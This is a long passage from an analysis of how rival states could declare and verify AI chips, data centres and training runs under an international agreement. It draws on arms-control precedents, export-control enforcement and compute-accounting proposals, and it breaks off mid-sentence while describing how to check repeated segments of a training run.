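In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm in secret, and state A offers it a better settlement in return for not arming. For the deal to work, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B doesn't try it. But the monitoring mustn't reveal so much else about B that A would do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the deal is worth 2 to B. If B arms in secret, it gains 3 more if A misses it and loses the 2 if A notices. If t is the chance that A notices, B honors the deal when its expected loss from arming, 2t, is at least its expected gain, 3 × (1 − t), so t must be at least 60%.

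The deal is worth 6 to A, and attacking a closed B is worth 4. If B opens up to degree t, the value of attacking rises by r × t, where r is the military value of the other secrets A would learn if B opened up completely. A keeps the deal only if 4 + r × t is no more than 6.

| Value to A of B's other secrets (r) | Highest t at which A keeps the deal | Values of t that satisfy both sides |
|---|---|---|
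| 0 | 100% | 60% to 100% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 60% to 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% to 67% |
| 4 | 50% | none |

In the last row, B would have to reveal enough for A to catch 60% of cheating, but A would attack if B revealed enough for it to catch more than 50%. Both sides would gain from a deal, but no level of openness makes one possible.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. The minimum level a deal needs is higher if the monitored state could arm quickly or if its new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. The maximum level a deal can allow depends on which other secrets are in the same place as the thing being monitored.

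*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is about arms control for technologies with civilian and military uses. As Katzke and Futerman summarise the argument, inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is in use throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions hold for AI, so Katzke and Futerman expect limits on AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence projects, which would look different from most civilian AI work and which nothing else would yet depend on.

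### Palaces, battleships and a missile factory

Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors to the trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The US was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, and senior American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons there.

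Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is less certain, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that the US would lift sanctions, whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors to visit civilian aircraft factories, which could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. A rival can see a large data centre's building and power supply from outside, as it could a battleship, but checking what the chips are doing is more like checking an aircraft factory's output.

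The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that careful design can ease the trade-off. The US first proposed inspecting almost any missile facility at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections on its own territory. In the second round of talks it proposed monitoring a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength. The change of Soviet leader in 1985 probably helped. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political changes at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

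Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third party could see everything and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that party, which may be hard given that inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

### Six things a state could declare

A state designing an AI declaration can follow the example of the missile sensor and look for the least detailed figure that still answers its rival's question. Possible figures differ considerably in what they reveal.

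| Item | What a rival learns | What it exposes | How well a rival can check it | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | The upper limit on national AI computing | Weakness, or reliance on smuggled chips | Poorly, because chips may be hidden | Months |
| Large sites | Where large training runs could take place | Targets | Well for listed sites | Years for locations, months for chip numbers |
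| Power capacity | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Weak points in the electricity supply | Fairly well from outside | Months to years |
| Finished training runs | How much compute the largest models took | Trade secrets about efficiency | Poorly without technical access | The figure stays true, but its meaning changes within months |
| Planned runs | What may come next | Business and military strategy | Only against later conduct | Days |
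| Evaluation results | What a model can do | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Only by repeating the tests | When the developer changes the model |

States can make a chip total less revealing by rounding it, but they should first work out what the rounding could conceal. A total rounded to the nearest half million can hide up to 250,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 58 days. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 hides at most 50,000, which would need 289 days for the same run.

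A state reveals relatively little by declaring its large sites. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and satellites can already see buildings of that size. The list is useful mainly because it helps a rival identify undeclared sites. If the rival's satellites find a huge new building with its own power station that isn't on the list, it can ask about that building. The list needs only the nearest city and the owner's name for this purpose. The state can withhold floor plans and details of substations and backup generators, which would mostly help an attacker, and give a single figure in megawatts for the power supply.

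Declaring the exact size of a finished training run can reveal how efficient a company's methods are. If a company matches a rival's model with a third of the compute, anyone who sees the FLOP figure can infer that its methods are about three times as efficient. A range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, still shows roughly how large the run was but makes this comparison less precise.

Evaluation results are the most informative disclosure about a model's danger because they describe what the model can do, not just what went into it. They are also the most awkward to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to the other side. Results can also mislead. Barnett notes that benchmarks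 often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to convert a score into a level of risk.

Sharing how a test works may be easier than sharing its results. Shoker and colleagues observe that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish safety evaluations because they can do so without revealing how to build a better model. Two governments could agree on tests for less sensitive dangers, such as a model copying itself to other computers, and report only whether their models stayed below an agreed level.

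### Plans and notice periods

Suppose state B declares in January that it will not start any training run above 10^27 FLOP before July, then starts one in May. B may have lied in January or changed its mind in April, and state A could not have learned which from any inspection in January.

A duty to give notice makes plans easier to judge. If B has promised to announce every large run 60 days in advance, it is free to change its mind, but a run that starts without notice is a breach whatever B intended in January. Two states might begin with these rules:

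- **Before a run:** at least 60 days before starting a run expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP, give the site, the earliest start date and an upper limit on its size.
- **Changes:** within seven days of deciding to raise the limit, start earlier or move the run to another site, report the change. Raising the limit by more than half starts a new notice period.
- **Growing runs:** report a smaller run before it passes the threshold, as soon as the developer decides to extend it.
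- **Afterwards:** within 30 days of finishing or cancelling a run, report its size as a range.

Advance notice matters most for states with the largest clusters. If a state declares a run the size of Grok 4's 60 days before it starts, a rival has 205 days until training ends on 100,000 H100s, but only 89 days on 500,000. The notice period makes up two-thirds of those 89 days. Quarterly reports alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer with 500,000 H100s could plan, start and finish the run between two reports.

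A state could defeat the system by announcing every run it might want, so that its rival learns nothing from a notice. The two sides could prevent this by letting notices expire after 90 days and limiting each side to, say, three active notices at a time. They could also compare announcements with the runs that followed, but a state may carry out only a few runs of this size a year, so a useful record would take several years to build.

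### How a compute figure ages

A truthful FLOP figure becomes less informative as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Estimates collected by Barnett put the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. If the yearly gain is g, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take this much after y years:

FLOP needed = 10^26 ÷ g^y

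Today, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak take 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many H100s could later produce an equally capable model in the same time. The middle row is an illustration, not a published estimate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the compute needed to halve | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 230 days | 33,000 | 11,000 |
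| 10-fold | 110 days | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60-fold | 62 days | 1,700 | 28 |

The figure of 28 chips isn't a forecast, since nobody knows whether gains at the top of the range would last two years. But even at the slowest rate, a site could do the same work after one year with a third as many chips. The range is also wide enough that two honest governments could disagree about what the same declaration means.

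States can respond by lowering the thresholds for what they must declare, perhaps after a review every six months. This brings back the trade-off, because lower thresholds cover smaller sites and more companies, so there are more places to check. If efficiency keeps improving, Barnett expects rules based on compute to become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

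### Keeping military computing apart

Barnett proposes that the US and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. He hopes this will build trust for a later verification agreement and help each government see whether the other is close to building something catastrophically dangerous.

A rival could use a declared list of data centres to choose targets. This is a serious objection to declaring them if, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a state might attack its rival's data centres to stop a superintelligence project. Barnett expects governments to resist tracking of the chips in sensitive military data centres. He suggests relying on satellite images, power supplies and purchase records for some of those sites, and cites the START inspections as a precedent.

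Katzke and Futerman suggested in 2024 that a state could address the security problem by keeping the clusters that might train a superintelligence away from the computers that run AI for its armed forces. Inspectors could then visit the training clusters without learning much about military operations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran divided sites in a similar way. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases, including some where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind needed for a nuclear bomb. They defend this omission because opening the bases might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept.

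Separation protects military secrets, but it doesn't make the training clusters safer from attack. It also leaves sites that the rival can't enter, where a state could train a model in secret, so the two sides would need to limit the number of chips in closed military sites. A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents looks safe today, when a run the size of Grok 4's would take 289 days on that many chips. A year from now, an equally capable model might take 96 days at the low end of Barnett's range and 5 days at the high end. Katzke and Futerman's proposal assumes that a superintelligence project needs the very largest data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that.

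### What governments already collect

A government can declare only what it knows, and companies own most AI chips. Laws that require companies to report on their AI work apply under different conditions, and few cover hardware.

| Rule | What triggers it | Covers computing clusters? | Requires reports before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes, once the developer knows it will pass the threshold |
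| US federal proposal, 2024 | A model above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Yes | Yes, for plans up to six months ahead |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | No | No |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | A public service that could influence opinion | No | No |

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers plan training carefully and allocate compute in advance. This also supports the case for advance notice between states. The Commission publishes a list of models it considers to pose systemic risk, but must protect trade secrets when it does so. The Commission says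 the threshold is under review.

The American proposal came closest to what an exchange would need. The Commerce Department planned to collect quarterly reports on training, security measures, safety test results, and the location and total computing power of large clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It would have kept the reports confidential. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, a company whose work no longer met the criteria would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

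Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) puts the proposed reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, with connections of at least 300 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s running at peak speed would reach the computing threshold. A cluster half that size would have fallen below the cluster threshold, although it could finish a reportable training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

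California's law requires safety plans, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents. China's 2023 rules require covered providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A government could not learn from either how many chips a company has. China's industry ministry presumably gathers some of this information, since officials publish a national computing total every quarter. Each government would probably have to begin by ordering its own companies to report this information, and the United States could use the 2024 proposal as a draft of its order.

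### A sample declaration

The following declaration uses invented figures. It counts chips by their 16-bit speed and covers the state's position on 1 January 2027.

| Item | Declared by State B | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | 2.5 million H100-equivalents, to the nearest 100,000 | Chip models and suppliers |
| Chips its companies rent abroad | 400,000 | Names of the companies |
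| Civilian sites with 50,000 chips or more | 12 sites holding 1.5 million chips, with the nearest city, owner and chip number for each | Street addresses and floor plans |
| Power capacity of those sites | 2.3 gigawatts | Substations and backup supplies |
| Closed military sites | Fewer than 50,000 chips in total | Number of sites, locations and uses |
| Runs above 10^26 FLOP since 1 July | Two of 1 to 3 × 10^26 and one of 3 to 10 × 10^26 | Exact size, data and training methods |
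| Planned runs | One of up to 10^27 FLOP at site 4 (400,000 chips), starting no earlier than 15 March | Purpose and design of the model |
| Evaluations | The most capable model stayed below the agreed level for self-copying | Scores, and all tests on weapons |
| Unexplained differences | Import records show 60,000 more chips than owners report | Names of the owners under investigation |

A rival can check some of these figures against each other before sending inspectors. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's overhead, so 1.5 million chips need 2.1 gigawatts, which is consistent with the declared capacity. The planned run would take site 4 about 72 days. If the site were still drawing full power for training in August, the run would have started late or exceeded its limit, and State B should have reported either change.

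The declaration gives the least information about the roughly 950,000 chips in smaller civilian sites. Each of these sites would need at least 58 days to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, but three of the largest working together could do it in about 19. Barnett warns that research on distributed training is making such combinations easier. State B could lower the reporting threshold to 10,000 chips, but it would have to name up to 95 more sites to account for these chips, and its rival would have to check them.

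## Checking a declaration of chips and data centres

In the sample declaration, State B lists 12 large sites with 1.5 million chips. Its rival, State A, can check that the list is correct by visiting the sites and looking for the chips, but it needs other sources to check that the list is complete.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's early checks relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

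### Sampling the list

Suppose B declares a site with 100,000 chips and gives the serial number of each. It has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, so 1% of the entries are false. A's inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The sample has to grow quickly if A wants to catch smaller frauds:

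| False entries among 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

A has little reason to go beyond 300. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 40 years on 1,000 H100s.

A random check of this kind finds no chip that B left off the list, however large the sample.

Inspectors can find undeclared chips inside a declared building by choosing racks at random, reading the chips' serial numbers and looking them up in the declaration. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could check a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

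The 95% figure also assumes that the inspectors can sample chips at every site on the list. If all the false entries are at one of B's 12 sites and the inspectors may visit only three, they have a 25% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they examine at each one.

An honest state's declaration can also contain errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. If B gave A a year-old inventory and hadn't recorded such replacements, a sample of 300 chips would have a 74% chance of including at least one wrong serial number. With a month-old inventory, the chance would be 11%. The two sides therefore need frequent updates and an agreed margin of error, or A will repeatedly accuse B of fraud when B has only replaced faulty chips.

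### Confirming that the chips are real

A serial number on a label is weak evidence because labels can be copied. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels in place of servers they had already shipped, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials in advance and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the cryptographic key that advanced AI chips contain.

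Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to enforce American export controls that they think could be working within about a year. Six of these concern where the chips are, and the other four concern who buys them and what for. They rate the six as follows:

| Method | In use today | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | In similar forms | Low | Low |
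| Visiting the site | Yes | High | High |
| Watching through fixed cameras | In similar forms | Medium | Moderate, mainly during installation |
| Directing staff on a live video tour | In similar forms | Medium | Moderate |
| Asking for random chips to be sent in | No | High | Moderate |
| Timing a chip's replies over the network | No | High | Low |

Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. They acknowledge that most of the methods depend partly on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify the documents they supply. They recommend combining methods, for example using network timing continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

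Export enforcement is also easier in some ways than checking a rival state's declaration. The US can refuse to sell more chips to a company that turns inspectors away. Some companies approved to receive chips for foreign data centres must already keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. State A has no such power over data centres in State B, so State B would have to agree to each of these checks.

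Some methods also prove less between rival states. Under the scheme for random returns, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip returned on time in Malaysia probably hasn't been moved to China. But if China sent a requested chip to the American embassy in Beijing, the US would learn only that the chip exists and was within a day or two's travel, so it could have come from a secret data centre.

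Live video avoids travel, but AI can now generate a convincing fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspector give unpredictable instructions during a tour, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Each fixed camera could be placed in view of another, which would record anyone who tampered with it.

### Location checks in law and in products

The network check times a short exchange between a chip and a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network traffic also causes delays.

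Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The check works only when a chip is running and online, so it can't track chips during shipping or storage.

A rival would need a more precise location check than an export agency does. The US can often use servers a few hundred kilometres apart to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai. State A must tell whether a chip is in the building State B declared or in a secret one 200 kilometres away. To rule out the secret building, A would need a reply within two milliseconds, so it would need a server it trusts close to B's data centre.

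Developers have built a simple prototype of location-checking software for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on similar software. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia describes it as opt-in. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location checks for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

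Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but say someone could manipulate the delays or take over a server. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more sceptical and think current chips probably aren't secure enough to resist tampering. A government has far more resources to tamper with chips than most smugglers do, so the method looks better suited to enforcing export controls than to checking a rival's declarations. China would also have little reason to trust servers run by Nvidia, and the US would learn nothing from them about Huawei's chips.

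### Accounting for chips that nobody declared

A can look for undeclared chips by comparing how many chips manufacturers have sold with how many it can trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes this comparison for the whole world with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

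These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI usually gives its totals that way. In January 2026, it put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Tracing a chip to its owner is much easier than finding where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located sites holding only 15% of the 20.2 million. The survey covered only large sites that public sources could confirm, so a more thorough search would find more.

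Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s running at 40% of their peak could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in about 14 days.

A state might also exceed that limit because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. If a government secretly took 300,000 chips from one of its own companies, the 15.7 million would still include them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, not who uses them or where they are. It relies on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and it leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total.

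Smuggling is the largest gap in an outside count of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of them. Epoch AI infers the rest by assuming that much smuggling goes undetected.

Trade statistics and procurement records provide some independent evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The American research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese procurement records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. The number is tiny, but such records can show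 which dealers and routes to investigate.

The larger a country's stock of chips, the more precisely it must be counted. If the US has about 72% of the 20.2 million chips, a 1% error is 145,000 chips, enough to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. If China has two million, a 1% error is 20,000 chips, which would take about two years to finish the same run. China would therefore need a more accurate count of American chips than the US would need of Chinese ones to have the same protection against a hidden cluster.

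The count would improve if manufacturers opened their records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors check samples of chip and server makers' sales records instead of reading them all. They expect this to give some protection against secret state projects, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips through suppliers that kept records. Baker and colleagues would also use records from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment.

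New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But the US and China have already bought millions of chips without such tracking, and inspectors would need Chinese consent to monitor production inside China.

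### How small a site others can find

Large data centres are conspicuous because of their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls a key feature for finding them. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the building could be as small as 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building would be unusual. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

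Koopmanschap and Barten assess how well each method works for sites of different sizes and what access it requires. The table below summarises their findings for sites that nobody is trying to hide:

| Method | Access needed | 10,000 chips or more | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Usually effective | Unreliable, because the cooling resembles a hotel's or hospital's | Ineffective, because the site fits in a 12-metre container |
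| Aerial images | Airspace | Effective, with finer detail | Unreliable for the same reason | Ineffective |
| Electricity records | The power company's cooperation | Useful, though smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar | Unreliable, because supermarkets and cold stores look similar | Ineffective, because millions of businesses look similar |
| Permits, sales records, interviews and informants | Varies | Many possible traces | Fewer traces | Very few traces |

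The estimate that satellites can detect only data centres with more than about 10,000 chips rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They add that the effects of concealment are very uncertain and understudied.

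In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged that a state would be less likely to hide a large training run on the seabed than in an underground or disguised site on land, mainly because large runs need constant repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Building an underwater site would also take specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, which others can watch.

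A hidden site of 10,000 H100s isn't very dangerous today. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold in a year, the site could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 145 days. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden chips to become infeasible sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones. They found that eight existing proposals for AI agreements focused more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

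People may reveal sites that instruments miss. Scher and colleagues, who propose an international halt to work on superintelligence, rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking other states, even for clusters as small as 16 chips. This seems optimistic for small sites. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it that year is 39% if 500 people know, but only 5% if 50 do. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 40 years before a defector revealed its scale.

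### Testing a declaration against power

A power estimate can show whether a declared number of chips is plausible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the power demand of a cluster of 200,000 chips at roughly 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Teague and colleagues reach the same figure per chip by adding the demand of servers and network equipment to that of the chips.

If B declares 200,000 H100s at a site and A estimates the site's power capacity at 300 megawatts, the figures agree. If B declares only 100,000, the site has 150 megawatts more than those chips need. B may have another 100,000 chips there, but it may also be using the power for other computing or have built extra capacity for a later expansion. A can ask B to explain the surplus and look for chips or building work that would support the answer.

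But A's estimate may be wrong. Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, but TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. A site estimated at 300 megawatts could therefore be using only 150, which is what B's declared 100,000 chips would need. To challenge B with confidence, A would need better evidence, such as building permits, the capacity of the site's power lines or the power company's records.

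The type of chip matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data centre in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

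This exposes a weakness in the sample declaration, where B gives its sites' power but withholds its chip models. B's declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents are consistent with its 2.3 gigawatts if most of its chips are about as efficient as the H100. But with an efficiency gain like the one projected for Omaha, the same power could run about four million H100-equivalents. B should therefore declare at least the generation of chips at each site, even if it withholds the exact models and suppliers.

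Power estimates are best for catching large discrepancies. If B hid 10,000 extra H100s at a site declared to hold 200,000, the site's power demand would rise by 5%, far less than the error in an estimate based on cooling equipment. Inspectors who compared the racks with the inventory would have a much better chance of finding the extra chips.

### What a rival can learn without consent

A can learn a good deal without B's permission. It can use satellite images to find most large data centres and estimate their power capacity. Public accounts and trade statistics give a rough total for B's chips, and A's spies may add to this. But A can't see chips' serial numbers in satellite images and is unlikely to find small sites that way.

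The US and China don't learn the same amount about each other from public sources. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then studies building permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes its public survey as covering sites within the US. Chinese analysts can also read the permits for US sites, while American analysts may find fewer comparable documents about Chinese sites. But the US can require American chip companies to show it records of their sales to China without asking the Chinese government.

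Site visits, electricity records, flights over data centres and records from B's own chip factories all require B's cooperation. Electricity records may be a good place to start, because they could help A tell a working data centre from a half-empty building, and Scher and colleagues consider them less sensitive than most intelligence.

Even if B allows none of this, A's analysts can use its declaration to decide where to look. Suppose satellites find 300 buildings in B that seem to use more than 10 megawatts and have cooling equipment like a data centre's. A's analysts can study 30 of them closely each year. If one of the 300 is a secret AI site and the analysts choose at random, they have a 10% chance of studying it in the first year.

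Suppose B declares its 12 large AI sites. This removes only 12 buildings from the search because, as Scher and Thiergart note, satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. If B also lists its large ordinary data centres and the factories that resemble them, it might account for 270 of the 300 buildings. The analysts could then study all of the remaining 30 within a year, so they would be certain to examine the secret site if B left it off the list.

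B could instead list the secret site as an ordinary data centre, and the analysts might pass over it if they don't check the list. But B would then have made a false statement about a particular building, which a former employee, a power record or a single visit could disprove. A broader declaration therefore makes completeness easier to check, because B has to lie about more of what it wants to hide instead of leaving it out.

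## Checking a declaration of training

State A may know how many chips State B has without knowing what B has used them for. B could declare one large training run and carry out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. A can first calculate the most computation the chips could have done, then ask B to account for all of it.

### The most that known chips could have done

If 100,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak for 90 days, they perform

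100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

No secret training run on those chips in that quarter can have exceeded this ceiling, whatever software B used. To calculate it, A needs a reliable chip count and an assumption about how efficiently B runs its chips, but no access to B's code or data.

When B accounts for some of its computation, the maximum it could have done in secret falls. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Suppose B declares a single run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000 chips. How much other computation could it have done on them?

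| Share of peak the chips could achieve | Most they could do in 90 days | Left over after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The remainder is large enough for a second run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the sample rules for advance notice, at 50% of peak but not at 40%. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50% in training, but that the share can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the hardware. At the same share of peak, 8-bit training would double every ceiling in the table.

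A would be safest assuming high efficiency, but this could make an honest state look guilty. If B did only the declared run, it used its chips at only 32% of peak and can't account for the rest of the capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could help B reach the assumed efficiency. That would give a rival useful engineering advice, but they think the gains would be limited and that B could pay for them.

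The two sides can also reduce the maximum possible computation by switching chips off. Scher and colleagues propose that states do this with any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and that inspectors confirm the chips stay off. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips were off, the other 40,000 could do at most 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

A less drastic measure would let the chips keep serving customers. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions need to send out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group of 128 H100s could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The proposal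 requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, but inspectors would have to enter the building and keep monitoring the connections.

If an agreement limited only how many chips each side could own, A could check compliance by counting them. To check any rule about how the chips are used, A needs evidence of what they computed.

### Repeating parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for chips to leave such evidence. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their saved snapshots and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts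 for each one.

A snapshot that no transcript explains would point to an undeclared run. If B had used 50,000 of its 2.5 million chips for such a run, a random sample of 150 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that every chip's log is accurate. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that someone could train a smaller model on chips outside the system.

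Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a transcript is genuine. A government that repeated every training run in full would need as much compute as all its developers combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) instead combines tests of every part of the transcript, which take little compute, with repeats of a few parts of the run. It builds on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for settling who trained a model.

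To repeat one segment, the inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the declared checkpoint at its end. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. The inspector therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

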